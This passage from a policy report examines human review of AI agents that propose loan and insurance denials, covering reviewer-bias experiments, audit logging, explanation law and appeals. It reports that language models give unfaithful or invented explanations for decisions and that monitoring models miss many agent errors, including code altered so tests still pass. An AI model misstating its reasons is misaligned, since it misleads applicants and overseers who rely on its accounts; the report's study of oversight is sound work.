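The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The AI's advice was right in some of those assessments, so the rate must have been higher among those where it was wrong.

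People also override software for poor reasons. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers paid the bankers according to how much a chosen borrower had returned in an earlier lending game. One group decided without AI, a second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

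Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They followed neither very closely, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the reluctance to follow the AI as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, but the grades still influenced participants' choices. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

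The experiment suggests that a warning about bias won't protect applicants whose loan files take days to process, since the warning failed even when everything relevant fitted on one screen. The experiment can't show whether an underwriter would notice that an agent had asked one borrower for more documents than another, because it presented every applicant as a complete set of six facts.

Extra time may not help much either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They got 74% right, or 73% if the AI had also suggested points to research. The AI alone got 75%, and ten people who never saw its answers got 73%. Research made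 participants more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed four questions with a model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not change overall accuracy, but it helped participants when the model was wrong.

Twenty minutes is more than many insurers would allow for reviewing a denial, so these results are discouraging for long files. However, the participants weren't specialists and had to search the internet for evidence, so a nurse with the patient's chart in front of her should do better.

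In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with quotations from its sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

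The quotations were both the main benefit and the main danger. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time if no quotation seemed to support the AI, but only 35% if at least one did. These percentages come from 25 and 23 decisions, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller. The result is still worrying for long files, because an agent that has collected documents for a week has many passages to choose from and could quote one that seems to support a wrong denial.

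The best evidence in favour of assisted review comes from debt cases. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave this job to 66 law students. The files averaged about 55 pages, with a limit of ten minutes each. Some students saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with the relevant passage highlighted in the original document. They were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes.

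Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to reviewing an authorisation or loan file, but it left out the hardest part. The AI worked from a complete set of court documents and a fixed checklist, and it could not influence what the file contained.

### What a reviewer can't see in a long file

A reviewer usually starts from the agent's summary of the case. Suppose an agent recommends refusing a knee scan because the patient's notes contain no evidence of physiotherapy. It links to the latest clinic note, which doesn't mention any. The reviewer can check that link in seconds and find it accurate, but the physiotherapist's letter is in another records system, which the agent never searched.

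Reviewers can use links to sources to check what a document contains, but not to confirm that no other document exists. Denials often depend on missing evidence, so this weakness affects the decisions that reviewers are supposed to check most carefully. Agents in Chen and colleagues' simulation left most of the relevant policy documents unopened.

Earlier mistakes can also become part of the file. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's error may become embedded in its later actions, evaluations and plans. An agent might send its request for notes to a doctor's old address on Monday, record on Friday that the doctor had not replied, and write a week later that the practice was uncooperative. A reviewer who reads only the last entry has no reason to check the address.

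*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Long files take more work to check, so reviewers may scrutinise them less than short ones, even though long files have more places where an error could be missed.

A review at the end also cannot make up for days already lost. An insurer can reduce such delays by having a person look at the case earlier, for instance when a doctor's office does not answer the first message.

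### Choices that make a review real

Reviewers could decide before they see the agent's recommendation, but the evidence that this prevents errors is weak. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors recorded their own answers first, yet when the AI was wrong they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. In a 2026 trial covered in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it as a first or a second opinion.

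The stronger reason for reviewers to record a decision before reading the agent's summary is that it lets the deployer measure the agent's influence. If a reviewer first approves a scan but denies it after reading the summary, both decisions are on record and someone can check which was right. Doing this for every file would use up much of the time the agent saves, so an insurer might do it for a random one in ten.

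Reviewers also need the source file. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the relevant passages cut law students' time by 30%, while AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. Highlighted passages are not enough for reviewing an agent's work, because the agent may have missed evidence. The screen should list which records the agent searched and which it did not open, and reviewers should be able to search the chart or bank statements themselves. The insurer could also have a second agent write the best case for approval, much as Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both answers.

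Time pressure also affects human review. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made pathologists' errors larger when they accepted wrong advice, but it didn't make them accept wrong advice more often.

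Rushed reviewers also miss errors when no AI is involved. Staff attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on a default-judgment file. Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The students took 14 minutes per file and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. A deployer can run the same comparison by giving a few reviewers unlimited time and checking how long they take and what else they find.

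Reviewers should not have targets for denials or for speed. Participants in a study by Gaudeul and colleagues said in follow-up interviews and workshops that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Even without a target, a reviewer who reports to the manager responsible for medical costs will probably guess what that manager wants, so it is safer for reviewers to report to a separate quality team.

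Reviewers must also have real authority. According to TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection paper on human oversight, organisations often assume this authority exists without checking. Small details of the software can undermine it. If reviewers can agree with the agent in one click but must write an explanation to disagree, a tired reviewer has a good reason to agree. The insurer could require a short explanation for both.

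The share of recommendations that reviewers change is a poor guide to whether the review works. Reviewers who reverse 4% of an agent's denials may be catching every error made by a very accurate agent, or only a small fraction of the errors made by a bad one.

An insurer can measure how often reviewers catch wrong denials by planting some. It takes requests that clinicians have independently agreed to approve, has the agent's software present them as proposed denials, and mixes them into the normal queue. It then counts how many the reviewers catch and blocks the rest before any denial letters go out. In some of these cases, the agent's summary should leave out a crucial document that is in the patient's chart, so that only a reviewer who opens the chart can catch the error.

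The number of planted cases also limits how precisely the insurer can measure the detection rate. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could be between about 28% and 54%. That is enough to distinguish serious review from automatic approval, but not to rank individual reviewers. The insurer should tell staff that it plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Managers should use the results to fix the process before they blame anyone.

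The insurer or lender should also send reviewers a random sample of the agent's approvals, without marking which files the agent approved. In lending, this can catch loans that borrowers can't afford. In insurance, it can show whether the agent approves one patient's scan and denies another's on the same evidence, which nobody would notice from the denials alone. The sample should also include requests that the agent closed or applicants withdrew.

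### A month of 1,500 denials

Suppose an insurer's agent proposes to deny 1,500 knee scans a month, and 150 of those denials are wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors stop 60 wrong denials and miss the other 90. At 20 minutes a case, the review takes 500 hours a month, or about four people's work. At one minute a case it takes 25 hours, and at the 1.2 seconds a case reported at Cigna it would take half an hour.

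To choose between these, the insurer needs to know the detection rate at each speed. Suppose planted errors show that reviewers catch 40% in 20 minutes but only 10% in one minute. The quick review then leaves 135 wrong denials and the slow one leaves 90. The slow review prevents 45 more but takes 475 extra hours, or about ten and a half hours for each one. If a reviewing physician costs $150 an hour, the insurer pays nearly $1,600 to prevent each additional wrong denial, plus $900 for the scan it approves.

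An insurer that considered only its own finances would therefore choose the quick review, or no review, no matter how much its patients lost as a result.

There are cheaper ways to reduce the 90 errors left after review. If the vendor halves the agent's errors to 75, the same review leaves 45. Adding a second reviewer would reduce the 90 to 54 if that reviewer catches 40% of the errors the first one missed. The second reviewer will probably catch fewer if both read the same summary, because they will miss many of the same errors.

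The insurer can also have reviewers spend more time on the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose 500 of the 1,500 cases involve missing documents or unanswered messages, and these contain most of the errors. With the same 500 hours, reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of those cases and seven and a half minutes on each of the others. The insurer has to identify the risky cases from facts in the file, because an agent's own confidence is unreliable.

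Very cheap tests may not be worth reviewing at all. Twenty minutes of the physician's time costs $50, so an insurer should pay for a $40 test rather than review it. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay low-value claims than to review them. PxDx changed that by lowering the cost of denying them.

### Should the law rely on human review?

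Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argued in a 2022 paper that legislators in Europe and North America are wrong to treat human involvement as a main protection against bad automated decisions. People mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, he wrote, so the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review.

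The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it requires the system's provider to make reviewers aware of the bias. Many of the causes, such as how the work is organised, are under the deployer's control. Awareness may not achieve much anyway, given how little the explicit warning helped in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

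In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, also questioned human review as a way to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). A bank would then have to answer for its lending decisions whether or not an employee had approved each one.

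Defenders of human review reply that people contribute something software can't. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. An underwriter can phone a borrower and learn that last year's drop in income was due to parental leave. Worledge and colleagues' results also show that review can work when people have time, a clear checklist and the original documents. In the example above, reviewers who catch 40% of wrong denials still help 60 patients a month.

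Accountability for outcomes depends on someone discovering the bad ones. If no person looks at refusals, the wrong ones may stay hidden, and nobody can be held to account for them.

The critics are right that if a law requires only a person's approval, a reviewer can comply in 1.2 seconds. That is a good reason to regulate the quality of the review rather than abolish it. A regulator could require insurers and lenders to plant errors and report the share that their reviewers catch. A company whose reviewers caught only 10% would then have to improve the review or stop using the agent to propose refusals.

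## Recording the case and giving the applicant reasons

An underwriter needs the case record to check a proposed refusal, and the lender needs it to write to the applicant. The letter can't give the real reasons if nobody can work out what the agent did. One account below describes agents in live use that checked identities for a credit product. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments, most of them on single decisions rather than cases that ran for days.

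### What the record has to contain

Most agents already produce logs, but engineers designed those logs for finding faults. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, consultants Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a team of agents they deployed for a US consumer credit product. The logs of the agents' tool calls didn't carry a case number, so an auditor who started from one applicant's refusal couldn't find out which documents and policies the agents had used. The consultants had to change every tool to accept and store the number, then test each tool again.

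Internal auditors also found that the agents were demanding extra checks under a policy the lender had already replaced. A person still had to approve the new version before the agents could use it. An entry such as "checked the policy" would have hidden this mistake, so the record needs to include the version of each rule and the dates it applied.

The case record also needs the versions of the model and its instructions, because a vendor may change either one halfway through a case. Even with the same versions, a second run can give a different answer, so the lender has to store the model's original output too.

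The model's input may differ from the original documents. Guda and colleagues' agents received only selected fields from the applicants' papers, after other software had removed personal details. If that software misread a payslip, an auditor who looked only at the payslip would miss the error. The record should therefore include both the fields and the payslip, along with searches that found nothing and files that the agent never opened.

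The shortened record below is for an invented US personal loan of $9,000. The lender refuses any loan that would take the borrower's total repayments above 35% of monthly income. A coordinating agent runs the case and gives the bank statements to a document agent.

| Time | Who acted | What happened | What the lender keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:02 | Coordinating agent | Opened the case and fetched the lending policy | Model and instruction versions for both agents; policy version 14 and its start date |
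| Mon 09:05 | Document agent | Found two monthly salary payments of $2,000 and a deposit of $600 | Links to each entry; accounts searched and not searched |
| Mon 09:11 | Document agent | Asked the borrower about the $600 | The message |
| Wed 16:40 | Borrower | Sent an invoice for two months of regular freelance work | The reply and the invoice |
| Wed 16:42 | Document agent | Condensed its notes to "$600, one-off" and dropped the invoice | The notes before and after |
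| Thu 08:30 | Document agent | Passed on a monthly income of $2,000 | The hand-off message |
| Thu 08:31 | Rule engine | Divided repayments of $760 by $2,000 and got 38% | The inputs, the rule and the result |
| Thu 08:32 | Coordinating agent | Proposed a refusal | The proposal and its stated reason |
| Thu 14:10 | Underwriter | Approved the refusal after four minutes | Her name and the pages she opened, which did not include the invoice |
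| Thu 14:20 | Mail system | Sent the letter | The letter |

The freelance work added $300 a month, bringing the borrower's income to $2,300. Repayments came to about 33% of that, which is within the limit. Tracing the mistake to Wednesday at 16:42 requires the full record, because the final summary shows only two salary payments, a correct division and a signature.

### Which agent decided?

The underwriter signed the refusal and the rule engine applied the limit, but the document agent's income figure determined the outcome. Guda and colleagues had the same problem in their own system. When one agent handed part of the work to another, the audit trail no longer made clear who or what had decided. They had to record the messages between agents, not just each model's inputs and outputs, because agents treated the conclusions in those messages as facts.

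A lender can make the chain easier to follow by recording the source of every fact used in the final decision, including which agent supplied it. A reviewer could then trace the 38% back through the $2,000, the hand-off message and the condensed notes to the missing invoice. Each agent also needs its own login, or the log won't show which agent acted.

Guda and colleagues proved that a program can check, from the case number alone, whether a record meets their requirements, and can send the case to a person if it doesn't. The proof assumes that every tool call and every call to a model passes through the logging system, so a single call that bypasses it can break the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only whether someone can reconstruct the decision, so a record can be complete even when the refusal was wrong, as in the case above.

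### Finding the entries worth checking

The full record of a case that ran for a week may be too long for an underwriter to read, so someone has to pick out the choices she should verify. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers only software engineering, so its scores may not carry over to loan or insurance files.

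One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user eventually objected to a decision the agent had made. The researchers cut off each session before the objection and asked eight monitoring models to identify the decision the user should check and the evidence for it. The best model scored 0.513 out of 1 for identifying the decision when working from the raw session. The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

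Sun and colleagues broke down three models' results by session length. On average, the models found correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

In another part, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 programs so that the existing tests still passed. The best score for locating the altered code from the raw files was 0.51. A lending agent would make a similar mistake if it completed every required step but calculated income by the wrong rule.

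Sun and colleagues wrote a program that organised the record without a language model, by grouping each user request with the actions and responses that followed it. In the longest sessions, this raised the average share with correct evidence by about 11 percentage points. A lender could arrange its case records the same way.

Even so, models missed too much for a lender to show its underwriters only what a model has highlighted. Underwriters should always see certain entries, such as any document that the applicant sent and the agent later dropped from its notes, and a simple program can find these.

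### How long to keep it

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Both duties apply to credit systems from December 2027. If a vendor runs the agent, the lender may not control the logs, so its contract should entitle it to them.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a US lender must keep its records of a consumer's credit application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. These records include the application, the decision notice, the reasons for the decision and any other recorded information that the lender used to evaluate the application. The period is 12 months for most small-business credit, and an investigation extends either period.

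These rules predate agents, but an agent's notes and hand-off messages seem to count as information used in the evaluation. The official comments allow a lender to keep only the data entered into a computer if the computer decides mechanically from that data alone. An agent that chooses which documents to open doesn't fit that exception. Another comment lets the lender discard a paper copy if it can regenerate the information, but a lender can't reliably regenerate a language model's output.

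An applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes the record after 25 months may later be unable to defend a sound decision. But storing bank statements and medical notes for years creates a risk for the people described in them. Lenders and insurers should limit who can open old records, and those in Europe need a reason for keeping personal data that long.

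### What a US lender must tell the applicant

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires written notice of any refusal of consumer credit, with an exception for very small lenders. The notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

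The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable as a reason. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also name the agency that supplied it and explain the applicant's rights to a free copy and to dispute errors, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*.

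A lender can't give "incomplete application" as its reason if it already had enough information to decide. If it asks for more, it must specify in writing what it needs, set a reasonable deadline and warn that it will stop considering the application if the applicant doesn't respond in time. An agent that asks vaguely for "supporting documents" and then closes the file would probably break this rule.

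Agents don't fit neatly into the comment's categories. The reasons must come from the factors scored if the lender uses a scoring system, or from the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed if the system is "judgmental". If the underwriter in the example read only the agent's summary, she reviewed an income figure but not the evidence behind it. No rule yet establishes whether the agent's factors or the underwriter's count, so a lender should be able to show that its stated reasons match both.

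The CFPB once gave more direct guidance on complex software. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific reasons. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the closest item on the sample form if it didn't describe the real reason. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records.

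The circulars interpreted Regulation B, and as Guda and colleagues point out, the 2026 amendments left its requirement for specific reasons unchanged. Withdrawing the circulars removed a clear official warning to lenders but did not exempt complex models from that requirement.

### Denial letters for medical care

When Medicare Advantage plans deny a request, they must send the patient a written notice in understandable language that gives the specific reasons and explains how to appeal. Since January 2026, a federal rule has also required these plans, Medicaid programmes and some other insurers to give the doctor a specific reason when they deny prior authorisation for anything other than a drug.

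When an employer plan denies a claim, ERISA rules require it to give the specific reason, the plan provision it applied and a description of any further information that could complete the claim. The plan must also supply any internal guideline it relied on, or offer it free of charge.

State rules can add further requirements. In California, a denial on medical grounds must explain the reasons clearly, describe the criteria used and give the clinical reasons. The doctor's copy must also include the name and telephone number of the health professional responsible. This partly answers the question of who decided, since the insurer can't name an AI agent there.

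A letter saying only that a scan "is not medically necessary" is unlikely to satisfy any of these rules. For the knee scan in the previous section, a useful letter would say that the insurer found no evidence of physiotherapy and list the records it had searched. The patient could then send the physiotherapist's letter.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European ruling on explanations arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as too weak. When she asked how it had done so, the agency gave her information that suggested her credit was very good, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest.

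In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. These decisions include scores of the kind in the SCHUFA case.

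An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted much more, including the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year. The full judgment, published by BAILII, rejects both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step as explanations, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggests the company might instead tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

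A European lender therefore couldn't meet its duty by sending a borrower the agent's whole case record, though it would need that record to write a short and accurate explanation.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that relies on this reason must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A lender therefore can't refuse to explain a decision solely because the vendor's instructions to its agent are confidential.

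### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

All these rules assume the deployer can find out the real reason. A language model will explain its decision when asked, but it generates the explanation the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not match what determined the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does match. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave answers driven by stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotyped feature.

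The best recent evidence is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted each decision on a profile that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A* is the predictors' accuracy, the score is

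(*A* with explanation − *A* without) ÷ (1 − *A* without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error and scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even when the other models were stronger.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next decision wrong after reading them. For the commercial models the researchers list, the figure was about 6% to 9%. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and towards four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

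In a task about predicting income, the models' explanations were more likely to mislead when the changed detail was education or occupation than when it was race or sex. This suggests that the models were failing to describe complicated judgements accurately rather than concealing prejudice. It is still a problem for lenders, who rely on those kinds of facts. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may give better explanations, but larger commercial models were not clearly better than smaller ones.

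A lender might instead use a score model to make the decision and a language model only to write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests this arrangement by giving language models each factor's contribution to an adverse decision and having them write an explanation. Of their errors about a factor's direction, 86% presented something that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For instance, having no checking account sounds like a weakness, but it counted in the applicant's favour in the German credit data. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the refusal, the model invented a reason.

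Leaving out the contributions doesn't help either. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), language models that had to infer which factors mattered generally ranked them differently from the score model. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an invented reason can be more persuasive than the true one, which makes such mistakes hard to spot.

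### True reasons that don't help

A reason can be accurate and still mislead the applicant about what to do next. Suppose the borrower in the example also fails a second rule, because it requires a year in the current job and she has worked there for four months. If the letter mentions only her repayments, she could pay off a debt, apply again and be refused under the second rule.

There may be several sets of facts that are each enough on their own for a refusal. The applicant can reverse the decision by changing facts cited in the letter only if those facts include at least one from every set. If the sets have no facts in common, the letter has to cite a different changeable fact from each.

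*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well 20 models explain denials under seven sets of rules, taken from computer access control and from US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Many of the denials had several reasons. When an explanation fully cited at least one true reason, a person who acted on it would still have been denied in 37% of cases. Acting on the explanation would have reversed the denial in 92% to 99% of cases for the five frontier models, and in 23% to 70% for smaller open models. The frontier models' average fell to 84% when a denial had four or more independent reasons.

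Even these figures overstate how useful the explanations were, because an explanation was counted as useful if any change to the facts it cited would have reversed the denial. When models wrote to the applicant, the specific changes they recommended would have done so in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

This makes the advice about four reasons risky for US lenders. If an applicant fails five independent rules and the letter lists only four, the applicant can fix all four and still be refused. Regulation B sets no maximum, so the lender can list the fifth.

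### Ways to make the reasons accurate

The most reliable method is to derive the reasons from fixed criteria. The agent collects the facts, a rule engine applies the limits, and a program lists every rule that the applicant failed. When Arunkumar V gave three of the weaker models the complete list of reasons, their explanations met the condition in 95% of cases on average. A lender can improve on this by using standard wording for each rule, so that the model cannot invent anything.

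This works for a limit on repayments but is harder for medical necessity, where a criterion may depend on whether a patient has had "adequate" physiotherapy and someone has to judge what counts as adequate.

Where a model does make the judgement, the deployer can test the stated reason by changing it and running the decision again. If an agent says that it refused a loan because of low income, the lender raises the income in a copy of the file and checks whether the agent now approves. There are several ways to get this test wrong:

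- A single run proves little. Answers vary between runs, so the lender has to run both versions many times.
- Changing one factor at a time can make true reasons look false. A borrower with two independent problems stays refused when the lender fixes either one, so the lender also has to change all the stated factors together.
- The vendor may have retired the model by the time the borrower complains. The lender should run the test before it sends the letter.

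The lender can do this without repeating a week of work by freezing the record just before the final decision and rerunning only that step. However, it then learns nothing about mistakes the agent made earlier.

The third option is to bar the model from the final step, so that an underwriter or clinician makes the decision and records the reasons. This suits medical judgements, which many states already reserve for clinicians. People aren't always right about their own reasons either, but a clinician can answer questions about the case and take responsibility for it. If she reads only the agent's summary, though, her reasons will repeat the agent's. Before any software drafts the letter, she should therefore record which criterion the patient did not meet and which documents she checked.

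For most loans, fixed criteria are the best choice for the final step, and an underwriter should handle the cases that need judgement. For care decisions, a language model should do no more than put the clinician's reasons into plain English. In both settings, someone should check the letter against the recorded reasons before sending it.

None of these methods would have caught the missing invoice. The rule engine applied the right limit, a higher income would have changed the result, and an underwriter approved the refusal. The lender could have added one sentence to the letter saying that it had counted the borrower's monthly income as $2,000. US law doesn't require that figure, but she would have known at once that it was wrong.

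## Hearing appeals and learning from them

A borrower whose refusal letter shows that the lender got her income wrong needs someone to correct the figure and reconsider her application. Patients usually have a legal right to this kind of review, but borrowers in some countries depend on the lender's goodwill. The appeal figures below come from real insurance decisions, but they don't separate denials that involved AI from the rest. The evidence on agents that act for patients comes from simulations and synthetic cases.

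### Where a patient can appeal

Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan has denied the knee scan from the earlier example for lack of physiotherapy. The patient or her doctor first asks the plan to reconsider, and can send the physiotherapist's letter. A physician who took no part in the denial must decide within 30 days, or within 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her health.

If the plan still refuses, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. The patient can then appeal in turn to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and a federal court. The hearing before the judge and the court case both require a minimum sum in dispute, and a patient who needs a scan soon would struggle to wait for either.

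People with private insurance also appeal to their insurer first. ERISA rules require an employer plan to use a reviewer who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did. If the plan upholds the denial, the patient can usually ask for an independent review, and the insurer must accept the result. However, Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* explains that federal rules limit independent review to denials based on medical necessity, which made up only 5% of denials in one study. In Medicaid managed care, a patient who loses the plan's appeal can ask for a state hearing.

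At every stage, the new reviewer needs the original records, not just the agent's summary.

People may have nothing to appeal if an agent closes a request as incomplete or keeps asking for documents. These cases can also be missing from the statistics, since KFF's Medicare Advantage figures for 2024, given below, leave out withdrawn and dismissed requests.

### Where a borrower can turn

No general US federal law gives a borrower the right to appeal a refusal or have a person reconsider it, but many lenders will voluntarily look again if she asks.

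If the mistake is in her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute it with the credit agency, which generally has 30 days to investigate. She can then ask the agency to send the correction to any lender that received the old report in the past six months. The lender doesn't have to reopen her application, so she may need to apply again. A dispute can't fix a mistake by the lender's AI agent, such as the dropped invoice in the previous section. She can complain to the CFPB or a state regulator, but neither will decide whether she should get the loan.

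European borrowers have the rights to human intervention described earlier. A British borrower can also complain to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to answer, and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman's decision binds the lender if the borrower accepts it. The ombudsman considers whether the lender acted fairly, so this route suits a mishandled application better than a dispute over a cautious lending policy.

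### How often patients appeal and win

Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed, or about 380,000. More than 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

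The reversal rate was even higher for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals. They won 97% of appeals against denials by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled half of the requests. The figures don't show whether software played a part in the denials.

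Winning an appeal took six days on average, and 17% of patients waited ten days or more, according to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from the nursing-home trade association AHCA/NCAL. Patients usually spend that time in hospital, where longer stays raise the risk of infections and falls, as HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* notes.

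Since March 2026, many insurers in federal programmes have had to publish their own figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 averages for the largest of these insurers. The Marketplace plans in the table are those people buy for themselves through the federal website.

| Type of plan | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
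|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage is not evidence of a trend. The newer figure covers only standard requests to large insurers, and KFF weighted it by membership rather than by number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente, whose members rarely appeal, therefore has more weight in the figure than its share of appeals.

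Differences in the appeal system may partly explain the gap between types of plan. Only Medicare Advantage plans have to send every upheld denial to an outside reviewer, and HHS OIG has suggested that this makes them review the first appeal more carefully. If so, a low reversal rate elsewhere could mean that insurers review appeals less carefully, rather than that their initial decisions are better.

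Insurers are also required to publish only percentages, not counts. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of denials does not have to disclose whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed. A rule proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the counts as well.

### Who doesn't appeal

In a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation, about half of privately insured adults whose household had a denial said they had challenged it. That is far above 11.5%, perhaps because people count phone calls that insurers don't record as appeals. Of those who challenged a prior-authorisation denial, 30% got the recommended care approved and a quarter got something else approved. Many who didn't challenge a denial thought it would make no difference, weren't sure they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact.

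Lack of information is a particular problem for people on low incomes. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports that over half of low-income insured adults who hadn't challenged a medical bill said they hadn't known their rights or whom to contact.

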